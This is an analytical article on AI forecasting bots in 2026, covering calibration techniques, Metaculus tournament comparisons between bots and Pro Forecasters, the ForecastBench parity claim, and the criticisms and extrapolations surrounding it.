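After combining its forecasts, a bot can adjust the result to correct for past errors. Platt scaling, which FiveThirtyNine's developers used, converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. A multiplier above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and one below 1 pulls them towards it. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, 80% becomes 89%. The developer estimates both constants from questions that have already resolved.

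*AI Forecasting in 2026* recommends Platt scaling because it produced small but significant gains on the bots' forecasts from early 2025. Bot makers disagree about it. Several in *Strategy advice* had tried extremizing, which always pushes forecasts away from 50%, and gave it up because it seemed to do harm. In the Spring 2026 survey, extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with score. These findings are compatible because Platt scaling uses data to determine whether forecasts are too cautious or too bold, whereas extremizing always treats them as too cautious. But a correction that fits one model may not fit the next. For example, one maker switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the season and found it overconfident.

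Capping is a simpler method that keeps the bot's forecasts within fixed limits, such as 2% and 98%. If a bot would have said 99.5%, the cap lowers its score by 1.5 points when the event happens and raises it by 139 when it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the bot's average score if more than about 1.1% of such forecasts are wrong. A bot that sometimes misreads questions or finds outdated news could easily be wrong that often, but a more reliable bot would lose points by capping.

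### What the surveys can show

In the Fall 2025 survey, capping looked like one of the most useful techniques for bot makers, but Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, the Spring 2026 survey, found no sign of a benefit.

| Feature | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculates base rates | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
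| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The two columns measure different things. The Fall figures for capping and base rates compare prize winners only with one another, so they leave out the bots that did badly. There were only 29 winners, and about seven of the top fifteen capped their forecasts, compared with four of the other fourteen. The Fall figure for research sources uses total score, which rewards a bot for answering more questions. The Spring survey used average score and covered only the 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. Careful makers might add sources and also keep their bots running, which would raise the correlation between sources and total score even if the extra sources did nothing for accuracy.

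Small samples also leave wide margins of error. The Spring correlation of 0.19 for research sources is compatible with true values from about −0.12 to 0.47. That range includes the Fall result, so the two surveys don't contradict each other on this point. For capping, the Spring range is about −0.33 to 0.28, so a benefit as large as the Fall survey suggested is unlikely for bots in general, though a modest one is possible.

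None of the 33 features in the Spring survey was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing so many at once. Four had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, when chance alone would produce one or two. The strongest was using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, with a correlation of 0.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.238. Roughly speaking, a finding this strong has a one in four chance of being false, so GPT-5.4 may well have helped. Looking up similar questions or prediction markets came second, with a correlation of 0.34. In Fall 2025, 34% of winners looked up similar resolved questions, and none of the other respondents did. If the benefit comes from reading market prices, though, those bots are partly relying on other people's forecasts.

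Even a significant correlation would not show what caused the higher scores. A developer with more money can buy a better model, make more calls to it and pay for more sources, and the survey doesn't separate their effects. The sample also overrepresents winners, who had to answer the survey to collect their prizes. They made up 62% of the Spring sample but 28% of the participating bot owners.

Makers who learn from their own results also struggle to tell which changes mattered. One maker in *Strategy advice* came 20th in Fall 2025 with a fairly simple bot, then added extremizing, blending with the Community Prediction, wider research, and a rule against forecasting without enough information. The bot fell to about 63rd. Its maker blamed the added complexity, but had made all the changes at once, and the last rule may have lowered the bot's score just by making it skip questions.

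## The 2026 tournaments and the dispute over whether bots have caught up

In 2026 the bots nearly matched the Pros. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported a head-to-head score of −1.25 for the Spring season. The Summer score, which Wilson published on 1 December, was −0.26. Metaculus published no comparison with the Pros for Fall 2025, so the last score before Spring 2026 was −20.03, from Q2 2025.

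| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head score | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| 95% interval | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |
| p-value | 0.247 (one-sided) | 0.935 (two-sided) |
| Pros among the top ten individuals | 9 | 6 |

The Summer interval is an estimate based on the score and the p-value, assuming the teams shared about 100 questions, as they did in Spring (99).

The Spring p-value is one-sided and the Summer p-value is two-sided. If the teams were equally good, the Pros would lead by at least 1.25 points in about 25% of seasons like Spring, and one team or the other would lead by at least 0.26 points in about 94% of seasons like Summer. The two-sided p-value for Spring is 0.494.

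Neither season's result rules out a real gap between the bots and the Pros. The Spring data are consistent with a Pro lead of up to 4.9 points or a bot lead of up to 2.4. With a true Pro lead of 4.9 points, the bots would typically give the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros. Summer's score is closer to zero but less precise, and is consistent with a lead of more than six points for either side. The average of the two seasons, weighted by precision, is about −1.0 (a Pro lead), with a margin of error of about 3 points.

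The bots have gained 18.8 points since Q2 2025, with a margin of error of about 9, which is much too large a gain to be noise. No change between the earlier quarters was distinguishable from chance. Little more than one point of the gain comes from Spring's smaller share of multiple-choice questions, the bots' worst type. The changed time limits can't explain the gain either, since they favoured the Pros. Without a Fall comparison, nobody can tell whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

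### How the Pros won 64% of the questions and barely led

Metaculus found that the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the Spring questions, or about 63 of 99. If each question were a coin flip, one side or the other would win at least that many less than 1% of the time. But the Pros' average lead was small, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

This can easily happen when one team is slightly bolder than the other. Suppose the Pros put an event at 3% and the bots put it at 6%. If it doesn't happen, the Pros win by 3 points, and if it does, the bots win by 69. If about one in 23 of many such events happened, the teams would tie on average score, even though the Pros would have won 22 of every 23 questions. The Pros were bolder than the winning bot in Q4 2024, and if they still were in 2026, that would explain the pattern. The average is the better measure of accuracy, since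 a forecaster can win most questions by giving the likely outcome a slightly higher probability than a rival does.

### Individuals and teams

The Pros looked stronger in the individual rankings. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot on the shared questions. The other Pro came 12th, behind the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas. In Summer, only four Pros finished above every bot.

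The Pros' team result was probably weaker than their individual results because they could read one another's forecasts. Each Pro's forecast already reflected some of what the others knew, so combining all ten added less. The bots forecast independently, so their errors were more likely to cancel out, and their team did better against the Pros than the top bot did alone.

The individual ranking also uses total scores, so it penalizes bots that miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, the fifth-best average among the leading entrants, but it answered only 71 questions and came 15th.

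### Question types and spiked forecasts

In Spring, the bots trailed the Pros on the 63 binary questions (−2.51) and the nine multiple-choice questions (−5.02), by an average of about 2.8 points across the two types. They led on the 21 numeric questions with continuous answers (3.47). For the overall average to be −1.25, they must have averaged about 1 on the other six questions, which presumably had discrete answers such as counts. Metaculus advises against giving these results much weight because the samples are small.

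Some of the bots' lead on numeric questions may come from "porcupine" forecasts, which have spikes at whole numbers. If the spikes double the height of a bot's curve at the true value, they add 100 × ln 2 / 2, or about 35 points, even though the bot has no better idea of the answer. Metaculus averages the curves of the bot team's members, so the team's gain depends on how many of them make such forecasts. If one bot in ten did, the team would gain about 5 points on that question, and if all ten did, it would gain the full 35.

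If Metaculus failed to convert four such questions to the discrete type, and every bot used the trick on them, the bots' Spring average would be about 1.4 points too high, more than the whole gap. There is no sign that this extreme case happened.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on the main site. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that three of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th of 551 in Summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in Fall 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in Spring 2026, respectively. But many entrants answer only a few questions. Among those who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54.

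The specialized bots did better. People took the first two places in Spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, 40 ahead of the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. Earlier that summer, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. In November, Alexander listed the Cup among the contests in which AI now equals or beats top human forecasters, linking to a September article in *The Economist* on the subject.

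With fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Astral Codex Ten noted in July that only two of the people in the spring top ten were in it again partway through the summer, and that Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they show that bots are as good as people. The Cup also ranks individuals, so it can't show how bots compare with a team of Pros who confer.

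### The parity finding on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presented more evidence from a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, made the term famous. ForecastBench combines dataset questions, which are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, with market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, including Metaculus.

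The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, has several models forecast, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, compared with values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

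Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, put the superforecasters at 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI systems at 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Perfect foresight would earn 100 and constant forecasts of 50% would earn 50. Harford's examples fit the formula

Index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score))

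On that formula, the superforecasters' 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0967 and the best AI's 68.8 to 0.0973, a tiny difference.

The comparison behind those numbers is much less exact. The superforecasters answered different questions in 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledged in its announcement that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Metaculus's tournaments avoid this problem because the bots and Pro Forecasters answer the same questions.

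Results on the two benchmarks also seem to conflict somewhat. A bot named cassi, presumably from the same company, entered Metaculus's Spring tournament and averaged 17.4 points on the shared questions, below all ten Pros, whose averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Cassi may have improved its system by July, and the Pros could confer, so this result doesn't refute the institute's finding. But matching the median of superforecasters who worked mostly alone in 2024 is probably easier than matching the Pros of 2026.

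### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest criticism came in *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It objects to the old human baseline and adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Discussion and updating are central to how they normally work, and the company cites research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

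Good Judgment also thinks the questions favour machines. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can work out much of the answer to both from a database, and neither resembles the unfamiliar political risks that Good Judgment's clients ask about. The institute, however, thinks market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

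ForecastBench also shows entrants the current market price, which they can copy. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market prices and that none demonstrably did better. An AI could therefore reach the top of the market questions largely by repeating what other people think. Its forecasts would still be useful to someone who wanted an accurate number, but copying wouldn't work on a question without a market.

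Good Judgment's own counterexample is weaker. The *Financial Times* backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that the system, which relied heavily on the market, was about as accurate as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat both in September 2025, when they put the probability of a cut at 100% while the market's stayed in the low 90s. But the US central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year. Under a log score, moving from 92% to 100% gains about 8 points if the forecast is right and loses an unlimited number if it is wrong, so one success is little evidence that such confidence was justified.

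Superforecasters had raised some of these doubts in a survey the institute published in February. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but several thought this would prove little. One said that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat it by chance. Less than five months later, the institute announced that AI had likely reached parity. Several companies reached it at about the same time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the result.

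The institute had acknowledged from the start that the old baseline was a problem, and it promised a new round with superforecasters in the autumn. Good Judgment replied in advance that a round run like the last one would only produce another baseline that would go out of date. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for a contest under identical conditions, which Metaculus says it already provides. Good Judgment answers that Metaculus's Pros are good forecasters but not Superforecasters, a name it reserves for its own team-based process. It has nevertheless cited the Pros' large lead over the bots as support, in a post published before Metaculus released the 2026 scores.

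Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell or promote. Good Judgment and Metaculus sell human forecasting, and Cassi and Preseen sell automated forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't depend on either side winning, but a dramatic result draws attention to its benchmark. Good Judgment reports that language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in client work, but it describes that sample as small, and outsiders can't check it.

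### Whether the bots will pull ahead

Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of what happens is random. If the best possible forecast for an election is 60%, a smarter forecaster will also say 60%. They think trained people are already close to that limit.

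This argument predicts a near-tie between bots and Pros, but fast-improving bots would also draw level with the Pros before overtaking them. The superforecasters' index of 68.9 doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how much of the gap to 100 is due to chance. The test is whether the bots stop improving at about the human level. A score of 10 against the Pros would mean that the bots gave the actual outcome about 10% more probability than the Pros did, and a single season would probably be enough to show it. A steady lead of 2 points would take about five seasons to distinguish from zero at the precision of the 2026 results. The tournaments cover much more than geopolitics, so the bots could win overall because of their forecasts of economic data without proving Kapoor and Narayanan wrong.

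People who extrapolate from past progress expect the bots to pass the Pros soon. In July, Astral Codex Ten took the trend on Metaculus's leaderboard of models with a fixed prompt, added nine months of progress for good scaffolding, and estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems, against 36 for the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, the best systems would match the Pros around January 2027. Models without scaffolding, at about 23, would do so in the autumn of 2027. An extrapolation from May 2026 gave a slightly earlier date for these simpler bots, around June 2027. All these dates assume that progress continues in a straight line up to and beyond the human level, which Kapoor and Narayanan dispute.

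### Why cost matters even at parity

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters would have a large effect even if they never improved again, because they are so cheap. He asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, and took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

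Bots are cheap to run, so they can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets, which a person has no time to do. This may also explain some of the profits that AI companies report, since a bot could make money this way without being a better forecaster than the best people. One founder told Alexander that a bot had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

Harford is more doubtful about handing forecasting over to AI, because much of its value can lie in doing it. Experts and decision-makers who work through possible futures together learn things they wouldn't learn from a machine's number. De Neufville agrees that a probability alone is of limited use to a decision-maker, but thinks this favors AI, because an AI can also explain its forecast and answer follow-up questions about the alternatives. Getting this from people is usually too slow and expensive.

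### Questions the tournaments leave out

Metaculus's Spring questions all resolved by May 2026, within months of opening, but decision-makers often want to know about the distant future, or what will happen if they choose one policy over another. Alexander reports that around November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

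A decision-maker may not know what to do even with a perfect conditional forecast. A weak economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a crash would be more likely when they won even if their winning did nothing to cause it. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. It is not yet known how well skill at the game carries over to politics.

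Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the usual method of projecting from past rates of change fails when the rate is rising.

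There is hardly any evidence on how well bots forecast rare political events. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander didn't accept these answers, arguing that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had done well. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, admitted that this conclusion was convenient.
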